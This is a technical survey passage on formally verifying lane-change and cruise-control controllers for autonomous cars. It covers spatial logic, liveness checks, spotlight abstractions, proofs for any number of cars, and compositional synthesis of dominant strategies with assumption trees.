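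The controller needs only one extra signal per lane change, but the signal has to arrive in time. A car must keep its claim until all nearby cars have received the signal. If the signal takes 0.3 seconds to reach them and the car waits only 0.2 seconds, two cars can again reserve the same space.

The computed rule is almost the same as the one Hilscher and colleagues wrote by hand, so the result also shows that their controller is safe when cars act simultaneously. The synthesis covers only two cars at a time, but Bochmann and colleagues extend the rule to all nearby cars, which is valid because any overlap involves a pair of cars. In general, computing separate controllers for several components that each see only part of the others' behaviour is undecidable.

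Cars already in the target lane raise a similar problem. A fast car approaching from behind may start to overlap A's claim just as A turns it into a reservation. The controller therefore adds a margin to both ends of the claim when it checks for overlaps. The margin depends on how much faster the other car may be and how long A takes to read its reservation. For example, at a speed difference of 15 m/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by 3 m before A detects this.

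### When a car doesn't know how well others can brake

A sensor can measure another car's position but not its braking distance. Suppose car E is at 60 m and its reservation, which includes its braking distance, ends at 105 m. Car A claims 100 to 145 m in the same lane. If A detects only E's body, from 60 to 65 m, the claimed space appears free. E's controller has E's braking distance and would detect the 5 m overlap.

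Linker (2017), in *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, examined this case with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The safety theorem holds with perfect sensors. It can still be proved when sensors show only the size of other cars, but Linker calls it "flawed" because traffic can look safe from one car's view while another car detects overlapping reservations. Linker's repaired controller lets a car reserve space only if neither it nor any other car detects a conflict, so the cars have to communicate.

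Hilscher and colleagues had already proposed a way of doing this, in which the car that wants to change lanes broadcasts a request. A car behind it on the target lane acts as a helper if it is not changing lanes itself. The helper compares the first car's claim with its own reservation, answers yes or no, and prevents other cars from entering the space between them. If nobody answers within a time limit, the first car may change lanes only if it sees no car behind it on the target lane. This is safe if the car's view is at least as long as the longest possible reservation.

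Bochmann and colleagues derive a simpler exchange. They add the step "read the helper's braking distance" to the state machine and assign it to the helper. An algorithm then determines which messages the cars must exchange to carry out the steps in the right order. The resulting protocol has one request and one reply containing the braking distance. The car that wants to change lanes then decides for itself.

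In *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information*, Ody (2017) checks whether an MLSL formula holds throughout a single sequence of manoeuvres, allowing for bounded errors in the measured times and positions. Translating the sequence and the formula into statements about real numbers makes the check decidable. The check can detect a violation in that sequence, but it does not show that every sequence is safe.

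### Three controllers that rely on each other

Each car has a lane controller that decides when to reserve space and two other controllers that handle speed and steering. Bochmann and colleagues verify them separately, using contracts like those between the street and ramp controllers in Kim's traffic networks. The front distance in the table is the distance to the next reservation ahead, and the safety distance is the length of the car's own reservation.

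| Controller | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No car ahead drives towards it, and a lane change never suddenly makes the front distance too short | The front distance stays above the safety distance while driving |
| Steering | The target lane is next to the current one | The car reaches the middle of the target lane and then releases the old lane |
| Lane | The steering controller eventually releases the old lane | New reservations overlap with no others, the target lane is adjacent, and the front distance covers both lanes during a change |

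The speed controller depends on the lane controllers in other cars as well as the one in its own car. When another car moves in ahead, the front distance may drop instantly from 200 to 60 m, and braking cannot prevent this. But the other car's lane controller guarantees that its new reservation does not overlap the one behind, so 60 m is still enough.

The lane controllers in turn rely on traffic having been safe so far, but the argument is not circular because it proceeds by induction over time. Exactly one component causes each event, and that component's guarantee for the event depends only on what has held up to that point. So if all the contracts have held until now, the next event cannot break one.

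With these contracts, a manufacturer could replace the speed controller without repeating the proof for the lane controller, as long as the new speed controller meets the same contract. Each controller still needs its own proof, and the proof for the speed controller involves the car's dynamics.

### From reserved space to measured distances

Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski (2015), in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*, connect the spatial formulas to quantities that a car can measure. For a car with speed $v$ whose brakes can slow it by at least $b$, the braking distance is at most

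$$d_s = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

They replace the condition for reserving space with

$$d_s < d_{\text{ahead}} \;\wedge\; d_{s,\max} < d_{\text{behind}} \;\wedge\; \text{no turn signal from the lane beyond}$$

$d_{\text{ahead}}$ and $d_{\text{behind}}$ are the distances to the nearest cars on the target lane, and $d_{s,\max}$ is the longest braking distance any car could have. The measured condition implies the spatial one. The real controller therefore allows only lane changes that the abstract controller allows, so the safety proof applies to it too. Cars can also meet the conditions without radio contact, since a driver's turn signal serves as a claim.

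Using $d_{s,\max}$ removes the need for a helper but requires a larger gap. A car at 130 km/h that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs about 130 m to stop. In the earlier example, A needed 40 m ahead and 40 m behind, which with its own length makes a gap of 85 m. If A does not know E's speed or brakes, it needs 130 m behind and a gap of 175 m. The steering manoeuvre that Olderog and colleagues propose also holds the speed constant until the car has changed lanes, so they require extra room ahead for the distance it covers. At 25 m/s, a 4-second lane change adds 100 m.

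The distance controller must still satisfy the assumption used in the induction. Olderog and colleagues model a car with air resistance and limits on braking and engine power. Their controller drives at the chosen speed until the distance to the car ahead falls to a set value, then holds that distance. They prove that the car never hits the one ahead if it starts beyond the set distance. The controller they prove safe switches abruptly between full throttle and full braking, so they also describe a smoother approximation.

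### Does every car eventually change lanes?

A car that never changes lanes satisfies the safety proof. Bochmann and colleagues point out that a driver who asks for a lane change is not guaranteed a reservation. Such a guarantee would be a liveness property, meaning that something desired eventually happens.

In *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, Schwammberger (2018) tested the 2011 controller with UPPAAL, a program that searches all runs of a model with clocks. The model had four lanes and three cars, all driving at the same constant speed. Two cars, A and B, were almost side by side and could both try to enter the lane between them. The third, E, always had room to change lanes.

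UPPAAL confirmed that reservations never overlapped, but it found two ways for cars to get stuck. In one, A and B claimed and withdrew endlessly without any time passing in the model, so even E never changed lanes. Schwammberger fixed this by making each claim last for a minimum time. In the other, time did pass, but A and B blocked each other forever. Schwammberger added a variable waiting period after each failed attempt, and UPPAAL then verified that A and B also eventually change lanes.

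Bochmann and colleagues suggest a random wait for the same purpose. If two cars each choose one of four waiting times at random, there is a 25 per cent chance that they choose the same one. The chance of five such clashes in a row is about 0.1 per cent. Neither method makes the outcome fair, because one car may still get its way far more often than the other. Schwammberger's doctoral thesis, *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres* (2020), addresses fairness for cars crossing urban intersections.

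The time needed for the liveness check also grows exponentially with the number of cars, which the safety proof avoided. The check took 2.7 seconds with three cars and 1,025 seconds with four, and it did not finish within a day with five. Each extra lane added only about 50 milliseconds. The pairwise argument does not work for liveness because a car can get stuck even if each of its neighbours, on its own, would let it in. A third car may take the space every time the first two resolve their conflict.

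In dense traffic, A may never be able to change lanes, however long it waits. At 25 m/s, the rear bumpers of successive cars on the target lane may be as little as 45 m apart, which allows about 2,000 cars an hour. A can fit between two cars only if their rear bumpers are at least 90 m apart. If the cars are evenly spaced, the lane therefore has no usable gap once it carries more than 1,000 cars an hour, although traffic can keep flowing safely at up to about 2,000 cars an hour indefinitely.

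A claim does not oblige other cars to make room. The controller checks only the space directly beside A, so A cannot use a large enough gap that stays 50 m ahead at the same speed. Bochmann and colleagues describe two extensions, in which the car speeds up to reach such a gap or negotiates with others to open one. Both need more sensor data and a model of how long the manoeuvre takes, and negotiation also needs more messages. If the other cars may keep the lane closed, A has no winning strategy. On its own, A can have at most a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other cars do.

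### Requirements with deadlines

A guarantee that a car will "eventually" get its new reservation is also weak for a driver whose exit is 800 m away. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) uses a version of the logic with clocks, which can require a car to have the reservation within, say, 20 seconds. Each car computes which sequences of traffic situations would satisfy its own requirements up to a time limit. A road-side unit then picks one sequence from each car and checks whether the cars can carry out the combination within their limits on speed and acceleration.

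If the unit finds a workable combination, it tells each car what to do and when, and the cars meet every requirement until the time limit. If it finds none, no solution exists in the model, but the cars can still avoid a collision because each has reserved enough space to stop. The search answers the question the local controller leaves open, but only for the cars involved and for a limited time.

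It also requires the cars to plan jointly again. If each of $M$ cars submits $k$ sequences, the unit may have to check

$$k^M$$

combinations, which is a million for six cars with ten sequences each. Bischopink notes that computers could check the combinations in parallel or that the cars could divide them among themselves. But the method had no implementation for use on the road yet, so whether it would be fast enough for motorway driving remained open.

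## Covering a whole traffic situation with a safe abstraction

A lane change in dense traffic may need the help of one or two other cars, and it must not endanger any car on the road. In *Can we build it*, Damm, Peter and colleagues (2013) developed a method for designing driver assistance systems that coordinate such manoeuvres. Engineers would use it early in the design, before building anything, when they know roughly what the cars can do and how they will communicate. The method assesses whether those abilities are enough for the driving task.

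### Two proofs for one driving task

The method starts from formal descriptions of the manoeuvres a car can perform and the messages it can send. Damm and colleagues then divide the problem. The coordinated strategy, which determines who sends which message and who starts which manoeuvre, has to meet a timed probabilistic requirement: the cars complete the task within a set time with at least a set probability. The continuous motion of the cars has to be free of collisions. For a lane change, the two requirements might be

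$$P_{\geq 0.95}\big(\Diamond_{\leq 20\,\text{s}}\ \text{ego in target lane}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\,\text{no collision}$$

The probability applies only to whether the manoeuvre succeeds. Other drivers may refuse to make room, and the system is still useful if this rarely makes the manoeuvre fail. Collisions must not happen in any run, even if every other driver refuses.

Suppose car A asks one car after another to let it in, and each agrees with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. A car that agrees needs at most 6.25 seconds to open the gap, and A then needs 4 seconds to move over. If each request takes 1 second, A can make nine requests and still finish within 20 seconds. The chance that at least one car agrees is $1 - 0.7^9$, or about 96 per cent, which is enough. If a slower radio makes each request take 2 seconds, A has time for only four, and the chance falls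 to 76 per cent, which is too low to make the system worth building.

The figure of 6.25 seconds has to come from the continuous part. Suppose the helping car starts 25 m too close. It brakes at 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, which opens 6.25 m, and then drives 5 m/s slower than A until it has opened the remaining 18.75 m. The proof also has to show that this braking does not cause a collision with the car behind the helper. If passengers tolerate braking at only 1 m/s², opening the gap takes 7.5 seconds, A has time for eight requests instead of nine, and the chance of success drops to 94 per cent. The designer can recalculate this probability without simulating traffic. The two results can be combined as long as every manoeuvre stays within the time and conditions that the strategy relies on, as with the contracts between the speed, steering and lane controllers.

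Stating such problems in one model requires a language that covers messages, deadlines, probabilities, opposing choices, and cars that come and go. Earlier languages covered these features separately. *Dynamic Communicating Probabilistic Timed Automata Playing Games* (Ehlers, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) combined them in a modelling language called DCS++ and a logic called DPTATL, which treat the whole system as a game. Peter, Rakow and Westphal worked on both this paper and the 2013 method.

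### Following a few cars exactly

Cars entering and leaving a motorway are a problem for any finite model, because the set of cars is not fixed. One solution is to count how many cars are cruising, how many are waiting to change lanes and so on, much as the ramp-metering models count the cars on a link. But these counts don't distinguish individual cars. If car A stops waiting and another car starts, the counts stay the same, so they cannot show whether A ever gets to change lanes.

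*The Spotlight Principle* (Wachter and Westphal, 2007) describes abstractions that follow a few named cars, those "in the spotlight", exactly and represent the others only roughly, in the simplest case as one summary car. Its example is platooning, in which cars use radio to form closely spaced groups, and each group's leader warns its followers before it brakes.

The number of cars to name depends on the requirement. "No two cars ever reserve the same space" is about two cars, so naming two is enough to begin with. They can be any two, because all the cars run the same program, so whatever holds for A and B holds for any other pair.

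The abstraction keeps every fact about the named cars. A fact that involves the summary car gets the value ½, which means "don't know". If $S$ is the set of named cars and $p$ a property of a car or a relation between cars, the abstract value is

$$p_S(c_1, \dots, c_n) = \begin{cases} p(c_1, \dots, c_n) & \text{if } c_1, \dots, c_n \text{ are all in } S \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

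Combining "don't know" with "false" gives "false", and combining it with "true" gives "don't know". A car can take a step in the abstraction unless the condition for that step is definitely false.

### A lane change with one summary car

Consider a simple protocol in which a car is always in one of four states: cruising, asking, changing lanes or holding a gap open. A car that wants to change lanes asks the car directly behind it on the target lane. If that car says yes, it holds the gap open until the first car has moved over. The requirement is

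$$\forall x, y:\ \Box\,\big(\text{changing}(x) \wedge \text{behind}(y,x) \rightarrow \text{holding}(y)\big)$$

The abstraction names two cars, A and B. For each, it records which of four states the car is in and what is directly ahead of it: the other named car, an unnamed car, or no car. This gives at most $(4 \cdot 3)^2 = 144$ abstract states, whether there are three cars on the road or 3,000. A model that tracked ten cars individually would have over a million combinations of the four states alone.

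The summary car has no definite state, so it can take any step that some real car might take. It can ask B for a gap, answer A, or do both in either order. It can therefore stand for a single unnamed car or a hundred acting one after another. Every real drive corresponds to a run of the abstraction, just as every real change in the gap corresponded to a transition between cells. If no abstract run violates the requirement for A and B, no two real cars can violate it.

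The same freedom produces false alarms. Suppose B is directly behind A on the target lane, and A has asked for a gap. Under the protocol, a car answers only if its own record shows that it is directly behind A. B's record shows this, but the summary car's record is "don't know", so the abstraction also allows the summary car to answer yes. A then moves over although B is not holding the gap open, which violates the requirement. The alarm is false because only B could have answered on a real road.

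### Testing an alarm with a third car

Toben automated the removal of such false alarms in *Counterexample Guided Spotlight Abstraction Refinement* (2008) and tested the method on platooning. A car can merge with the car ahead, becoming a follower with a link to that car. A leader can also split from the car behind it, which then becomes a leader and drops its link. The requirement is that a leader never has a link to a car in front.

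With two named cars, A and B, the check found a possible violation. In it, A merged with B and became its follower. Then the summary car split from A, as though A had been following it. This made A a leader, but A was still linked to B.

To test the alarm, the program adds a third named car and searches for a run in which that car does what the summary car did. It finds none, because A is following B and no other car can split from A. The program then forbids this step for the summary car and repeats the original check.

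| Check | Named cars | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the requirement hold? | 2 | possible violation | 6 s |
| Could a real car have caused it? | 3 | no | 42 s |
| Does it hold without that step? | 2 | yes | 8 s |

The proof took less than a minute on a 3 GHz computer and covers any number of cars. The method can also confirm violations, because any violation that does not involve the summary car is real. When Toben checked the false statement that no car ever becomes a follower, he found a possible violation in 3 seconds with one named car and reproduced it in 7 seconds with two.

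The table also shows how much more computation an additional named car can require, although the check with three cars also had a longer formula. Toben shows that the problem is undecidable in general, because a chain of linked cars can store numbers of any size and so simulate a computer. The procedure may therefore keep adding named cars without ever settling an alarm. Three were enough in the platooning example and in a second example about radio networks.

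This platooning model has no positions or speeds. Cars merge in a single step, however far apart they are, so the proof covers which cars are linked to which but doesn't rule out crashes. Wachter and Westphal show how to add some distance information. The designer chooses relations such as "within 50 m of the named car", and the abstraction records, for each state and each combination of relations, whether at least one car matches both. Four states and one relation need eight yes-or-no entries, which give at most 256 descriptions of the traffic around one named car. With three relations there are 32 entries and up to about 4 billion descriptions.

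### A spotlight that moves with the car

The cars that matter to a lane change do not stay the same. The car behind A on the target lane may have dropped back ten seconds later, and a faster one may have taken its place. Toben, Westphal and Rakow (2010), in *Spotlight Abstraction of Agents and Areas*, therefore propose following an area around the ego vehicle instead of a fixed set of cars. With $\text{pos}(c)$ for the position of car $c$ and $r$ for the radius, the named cars at any moment are

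$$S = \{\, c \;:\; |\text{pos}(c) - \text{pos}(\text{ego})| \leq r \,\}$$

The model represents a car exactly while it is inside the area and as part of the summary while it is outside. The area can also be fixed, for instance around a junction or a motorway exit.

The abstraction does not record where the summarised cars are, so a new car could appear anywhere in the area, even right beside A during a lane change. Every lane change would then look unsafe. Real cars have to cross the edge of the area first. If the radius is 100 m and no car approaches A at a relative speed of more than 15 m/s, a car from outside needs at least 6.7 seconds to reach A, which is enough time for a 4-second lane change. The abstraction needs limits of this kind, based on how cars move, but Toben and colleagues left them to future work.

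The area may also contain many cars. At 25 m/s, with the 45 m reservations from the lane-change controller, a 200 m stretch of road holds up to five cars per lane, or 15 on three lanes. With only five speed bands per car, their speeds alone have about 31 billion combinations.

### From two cars to a whole motorway

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that any number of cars in any number of lanes avoid collisions, using a model that includes positions, speeds and accelerations. It proves a property of two cars and then shows that the property extends to all the other cars, without using a summary car.

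Suppose every car can brake by at least $b$ and none can brake by more than $B$. With $x$ for position and $v$ for speed, a follower $f$ is safely behind a leader $\ell$ if

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} \;<\; x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}$$

The left side is where the follower stops with the weakest brakes, and the right side is where the leader stops with the strongest. For two cars at 25 m/s with $b = 5$ and $B = 7.8$ m/s², the follower needs 62.5 m to stop and the leader 40.1 m, so the distance between them must exceed 22.4 m. The reservation method would require the full 62.5 m because it leaves out the leader's braking distance.

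The follower also needs time to react. Let $\varepsilon$ be the longest time between two decisions and $a$ the strongest acceleration. The follower may choose its acceleration freely only if

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \Big(\frac{a}{b} + 1\Big)\Big(\frac{a}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v_f\Big) \;<\; x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}$$

The added term is the distance the follower covers while accelerating fully for time $\varepsilon$, plus the extra braking distance due to its higher speed. With $a = 2.5$ m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the term is 7.6 m and the required distance grows to 30 m. With a reaction time of 1 second, the required distance grows to 62 m. If the condition fails, the follower must brake at a rate of at least $b$ or, if it has already stopped, stay stopped.

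Now take three cars $i$, $j$ and $k$ in a lane, with $k$ in front. If $i$ is safely behind $j$, and $j$ is safely behind $k$, then

$$x_i + \frac{v_i^2}{2b} \;<\; x_j + \frac{v_j^2}{2B} \;\leq\; x_j + \frac{v_j^2}{2b} \;<\; x_k + \frac{v_k^2}{2B}$$

The middle step holds because $b$ is at most $B$. So $i$ is also safely behind $k$ and, by repeating the argument, behind every car further ahead. Reaction delays therefore cannot build up along a line of cars and make the last ones crash. Only the proof for two cars uses the equations of motion. If a manufacturer changes the cruise control, it has to redo only that proof.

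Loos and colleagues model a lane change as a car that appears on the new lane, occupies both lanes for a while and then disappears from the old one. It may appear only at a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. In their example this requires 22.4 m on either side, so a 5 m car needs a gap of about 50 m. Any number of cars may appear and disappear at the same time, so the proof also covers simultaneous lane changes and traffic from ramps. They checked the two-car part of the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

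They also explain why manoeuvres that are safe on their own may not be safe together. Suppose two cars enter a lane at the same time, one just ahead of car M and one just behind it. M would have to slow down for the first and speed up for the second, which it cannot do at once. A proof that covers only one lane change and its helpers would miss this conflict. A spotlight abstraction should reveal it, since the summary car could send M the second request, and adding a third named car would confirm that the conflict is real. The designer could then have each car accept only one request at a time. The conflict does not arise in the model of Loos and colleagues, because no car has to make room for another.

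The proof assumes a straight road on which every car obeys these rules and receives accurate information about the car ahead within the time $\varepsilon$. The team left curves, sensor errors and sensors that update at different times for later work. A single driver who cuts in 10 m ahead of another car at the same speed breaks the assumptions.

### Neighbours that stand for everyone

With simpler dynamics, a program can do much of this reasoning automatically. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn, 2025) surveys results on systems with an unspecified number of similar components. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "follow" and "catch up", with rules for continuous motion in each. It is linear if those rules set only linear limits on rates of change, such as a speed between 20 and 30 m/s.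 The safety requirements have the form "for all cars".

A requirement of this form can be checked on a few neighbouring cars instead of the whole lane. Suppose all cars in a lane drive between 20 and 30 m/s, and each measures the gap ahead once a second. If the gap is less than 30 m, the car drives at 20 m/s until the next measurement. The claim is that no gap ever falls below 20 m.

If a gap ever fell below 20 m, there would be a first time this happened, between one car and the car directly ahead of it. At the last measurement before then, their gap was either less than 30 m or at least 30 m. If it was less than 30 m, the rear car drives at the lowest speed allowed, so the gap cannot shrink. If it was at least 30 m, it shrinks by at most 10 m in a second, which leaves at least 20 m. Both cases contradict the assumption that the gap fell below 20 m. The argument involves only these two cars,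 so checking two cars covers a lane of any length, provided that cars entering the lane leave at least 30 m ahead and behind. If an entering car left only 20 m behind it, the following car could have measured its gap just before the other car moved in, and could close to 10 m before measuring again.

If each controller also reacts to the car behind it or the car two ahead, the check must include a few more neighbours, but their number still does not depend on the amount of traffic. The method fails if a car's behaviour depends on the whole lane, for example on the lane's average speed. It also does not apply to a requirement such as "some car will eventually let A in", because a failure involves every car that could have let A in.

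Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn also consider descriptions that leave some values open. In the example, let $T$ be the gap below which a car slows down, $G$ the smallest gap allowed and $\delta$ the time between measurements in seconds. The same argument gives

$$T \geq G + 10\,\delta$$

A designer who wants a smallest gap of 20 m can choose $T = 30$ m with one measurement per second, or $T = 25$ m with two. The analysis gives a condition on the design instead of a yes or no for one version. Linear limits cannot describe a braking distance exactly, since it grows with the square of the speed. The proof by Loos and colleagues handles such distances, but they had to find the safe-distance formula themselves before the theorem prover could check it.

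### Coordinating cars and accounting for them

In 2016, Damm and colleagues wrote that the tree search of Frese and Beyerer and the other planners in Frese's survey can analyse only a small number of vehicles, whereas their own safe abstractions take into account "the complete traffic situation". This compares two different quantities, the number of vehicles a planner controls (two to six in Frese's simulations) and the number of vehicles a proof accounts for, most of which no planner controls.

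The methods also differ in what they allow the remaining cars to do:

| Work | Cars coordinated | Cars accounted for | What the other cars may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frese, tree search | 2 to 6 | all detected cars | follow one predicted path each |
| Toben, platooning | 2 per merge | any number | any step the platooning rules allow |
| Loos and colleagues | none | any number | anything the cruise control and lane-change rules allow |
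| Damm and colleagues, 2016 examples | 2 or 3 | the same 2 or 3 | no other cars |

The claim is right in principle, because a model that includes everything a car might do is a much stronger basis for a guarantee than one forecast per car. But the 2016 paper does not demonstrate this on a large traffic situation. Its examples have two and three cars, and the model records only whether two of them are still side by side and whether each car accelerates, brakes or keeps its speed. Hilscher and colleagues and Loos and colleagues had both published proofs for any number of cars earlier, in 2011.

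A summary car also does nothing to reduce the cost of coordination, because every car in the joint manoeuvre has to be a named car. In the protocol with four states, $k$ named cars have up to

$$\big(4\,(k+1)\big)^k$$

abstract states. That is 144 for two cars, 4,096 for three and about 480 million for six, still without positions or speeds. The exponential growth in Frese's joint tree returns as soon as the same number of cars have to cooperate.

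Accounting for all the other cars protects A from collisions but does not guarantee that it reaches the target lane. The summary car can refuse every request, and this failure could really happen, since real drivers can refuse too. The 2013 method allows for this by requiring success only with a certain probability, but the result then depends on how well the designer estimates what other drivers will do. If each car in the first example agrees with a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3, nine requests succeed only 92 per cent of the time and the system misses its target of 95 per cent, although the proof that the cars do not collide still holds.

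## What a vehicle must know about its neighbours' plans

When a lane change depends on another car's help, a planner can estimate how likely the other driver is to agree, or it can request the other car's plan. If it requests the plan, the designer must determine how much of it the first car needs. Computing all the cars' controllers together would avoid this question, but it is much harder than computing one.

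Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, studied how to find a set of programs, one per processor, whose joint behaviour meets a temporal logic requirement whatever the environment does. For a single program, the search takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. They proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a solution exists for two programs that each receive inputs the other does not. The proof uses a requirement that forces the two programs to imitate an arbitrary computer, so an algorithm that settled every such case would also have to predict what any computer eventually does, which no algorithm can do. The problem is decidable for some arrangements, such as a pipeline in which each program passes data to the next, but the time needed grows faster with the number of programs than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

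Requirements like the one in the proof may never come up in practice, and researchers have looked for an easier class of problems. One approach computes the controllers one at a time and places weaker requirements on each.

### Best effort instead of a guarantee

A car often has no winning strategy, because a tyre may burst just as an obstacle appears. Damm and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, therefore compare strategies one situation at a time. Let $\gamma$ be everything the environment does during a run and $\varphi$ the requirement. A strategy $s$ is dominant if, for every other strategy $t$ and every $\gamma$,

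$$\text{run}(t,\gamma) \models \varphi \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{run}(s,\gamma) \models \varphi$$

A dominant strategy may fail, but only where every other strategy would have failed too. Damm and Finkbeiner call this "remorsefree", since there is never reason to regret the choice. If the objectives are ranked by priority, the dominant strategy must get at least as far down the list as any other.

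Their example is a driver assistance system that should keep a safe distance and, with lower priority, avoid braking. It can brake always, never, or only after a warning about an obstacle. None of these strategies is winning, because of the tyre. Braking all the time is clearly worse than braking after a warning. Braking after a warning is dominant if the model includes lanes and gives warnings only for obstacles in the car's own lane. In a model without lanes it is not dominant, because the obstacle may be in the next lane, and then it would have been better not to brake. The lack of a dominant strategy can therefore be a sign that the model needs more information.

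### Combining strategies computed separately

For safety requirements, dominant strategies can be computed separately and then combined. Damm and Finkbeiner (2014) prove in *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* that if $s_1$ is dominant for one car and $s_2$ for another, the pair is dominant for both cars together. Suppose the pair violates the requirement in a situation where some other pair would have met it. Then there is a first step at which the violation becomes unavoidable. If a different action by the first car at that step could have prevented the violation, $s_1$ was not dominant. Otherwise, the second car could have prevented it, so $s_2$ was not dominant. A final check must determine whether the combined strategy is also winning.

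The argument fails for requirements that something eventually happen. Suppose two cars both have to confirm a manoeuvre, in either order. Car A can wait for B's confirmation before sending its own. If B confirms, A does too. If B never confirms, nothing A does can meet the requirement. Waiting is therefore a dominant strategy for A, and by symmetry for B, but if both cars wait, neither ever confirms. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis* (2020) gives a similar example with two messages and avoids the problem by computing the strategies in sequence, so that later ones can rely on earlier ones.

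Damm and Finkbeiner instead count the steps a strategy takes. With a limit of five steps, waiting is no longer dominant, because A may exceed the limit by waiting when confirming at once would have met it. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (2022) objects that a good limit is hard to choose, because every strategy counts as dominant if the limit is too small, and synthesis becomes infeasible if it is too large.

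### Two cars side by side

Damm and colleagues apply dominance to a car, the ego vehicle, that cannot change lanes because another car is beside it. The ego vehicle has to get ahead of this neighbour or drop behind. At every step, both cars choose at the same time whether to accelerate, brake or keep their speed, and they stay side by side as long as they make the same choice.

The ego vehicle has no dominant strategy. Any strategy it follows is a fixed rule, so some sequence of choices by the neighbour happens to match it at every step, and the ego vehicle never gets away. Against the same sequence, a strategy with a different first action would have let it get away at once, so the ego vehicle has reason for remorse. This argument requires only that the matching sequence is possible, not that the neighbour is hostile or able to predict anything.

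Now suppose the neighbour announces its next action before the ego vehicle chooses. The ego vehicle can then accelerate if the neighbour will brake, brake if the neighbour will accelerate, and do either if the neighbour will keep its speed. The ego vehicle now has a winning strategy and gets away in one step. It would even be enough for the neighbour to rule out only accelerating in the next step, because the ego vehicle could then accelerate.

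The announcement makes the neighbour commit earlier but doesn't remove any of its possible actions, and the neighbour may not have to commit immediately. At 25 m/s, reaching an exit 800 m away takes 32 seconds. If opening a gap takes 10 seconds and moving over takes 4, the neighbour can wait up to 18 seconds before committing.

Knowing the next action is no longer enough if the ego vehicle also wants to save fuel by keeping its speed, as a second priority. It then has to choose between plans such as these:

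| Ego vehicle's plan | Neighbour never changes speed | Neighbour changes speed at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep speed | fails to get away | gets away and saves fuel |
| Accelerate once, then keep speed | gets away | gets away at best, without saving fuel |

If the neighbour announces that it will keep its speed for one more step, the ego vehicle still doesn't know whether to wait. It needs to know whether the neighbour will ever change speed, which may depend on events far in the future.

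### Assumption trees

Damm and colleagues describe the necessary information with assumption trees. At each step, an assumption tree branches twice. The first set of branches represents the promises that the neighbour may choose between, and the second represents the actions that each promise still allows. For example, a tree for the assumption "the neighbour changes speed within three steps" starts with three promises:

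1. It accelerates or brakes in the first step.
2. It keeps its speed once, then accelerates or brakes.
3. It keeps its speed twice, then accelerates or brakes.

After the change, the neighbour may do anything. Under this assumption, the ego vehicle's dominant strategy is to keep its speed, which achieves both objectives. Another tree adds the promise "never change speed". Under this promise, the ego vehicle's strategy is to alternate between accelerating and braking; otherwise, it is to keep its speed.

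Earlier methods usually repaired an impossible requirement by forbidding some of the environment's behaviour. An assumption tree can allow all of the neighbour's behaviour and restrict only the timing of its decisions. These weaker assumptions leave the neighbour more freedom.

The ego vehicle finds out which promise applies by simulating a copy of the neighbour's strategy, rather than by receiving the promise as a message. This works if one designer computes both strategies. On the road, it would require manufacturers to share their planners and keep the copies up to date, and a human driver has no strategy to copy.

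To find suitable trees, the method builds a tree automaton, a finite machine that reads a tree from the root downwards and accepts or rejects it. The method starts with a simpler automaton that checks whether any other choice of actions by the ego vehicle would have done better on a single path. The tree automaton runs this check on every path of a tree whose nodes are labelled with the ego vehicle's actions. Since a node can have any number of promises, the method writes promise number $n$ as $n$ zeros followed by a one, so that each choice becomes a series of yes-or-no branches. The tree automaton accepts exactly the trees whose labels form a dominant strategy.

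### Passing assumptions to a third car

With more than two cars, the neighbour may need information too. Damm and colleagues order the cars by priority. They first compute the assumption trees of the most important car, then those of the next car that also satisfy the first car's assumptions, and so on. Their example has a third car driving ahead of the neighbour:

| Priority | Car | What it has to do | What it needs to know |
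|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ego vehicle | get ahead of or behind the neighbour, preferably at constant speed | whether the neighbour will change speed |
| 2 | neighbour | not get faster than the car ahead | the next action of the car ahead |
| 3 | car ahead | not accelerate in a bend | whether a bend begins in two steps |

The ego vehicle assumes that the neighbour either never changes speed or does so within three steps. Damm and colleagues first choose a simple strategy for the neighbour, which alternates between braking and accelerating. This satisfies the ego vehicle's assumption, so the ego vehicle can keep its speed. But the neighbour may accelerate only if the car ahead accelerates one step later, so the strategy relies on the car ahead accelerating at least every other step. This condition fails if the car ahead doesn't accelerate for several steps in a row, as may happen in a long bend.

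It is enough to make the weaker assumption that the neighbour knows one step in advance whether the car ahead will brake or keep its speed. If a bend appears in the road data at step 1, the car ahead plans to brake at step 3. The neighbour knows this from its copy of the strategy and brakes at step 2, while the ego vehicle keeps its speed, so the two are no longer side by side. The only remaining assumptions concern the road, which no car controls, so the designer must choose trees that allow every possible sequence of bends.

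The formulas also have a solution that needs no information, in which the neighbour brakes at every step. The neighbour then never gets faster than the car ahead, and the ego vehicle gets away immediately. This is possible because the model contains no speeds, so a car can brake forever without stopping. A model with speeds would rule out this solution but would also have many more states.

### What the automata cost

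The theorem about passing on assumptions holds for any number of cars. Damm and colleagues illustrate it with assumption trees they chose by hand for two and three cars, and give no running times or complexity bound. Finding a dominant strategy without assumption trees is a simpler problem, and the 2014 paper gives it the same doubly exponential worst case as finding a winning strategy.

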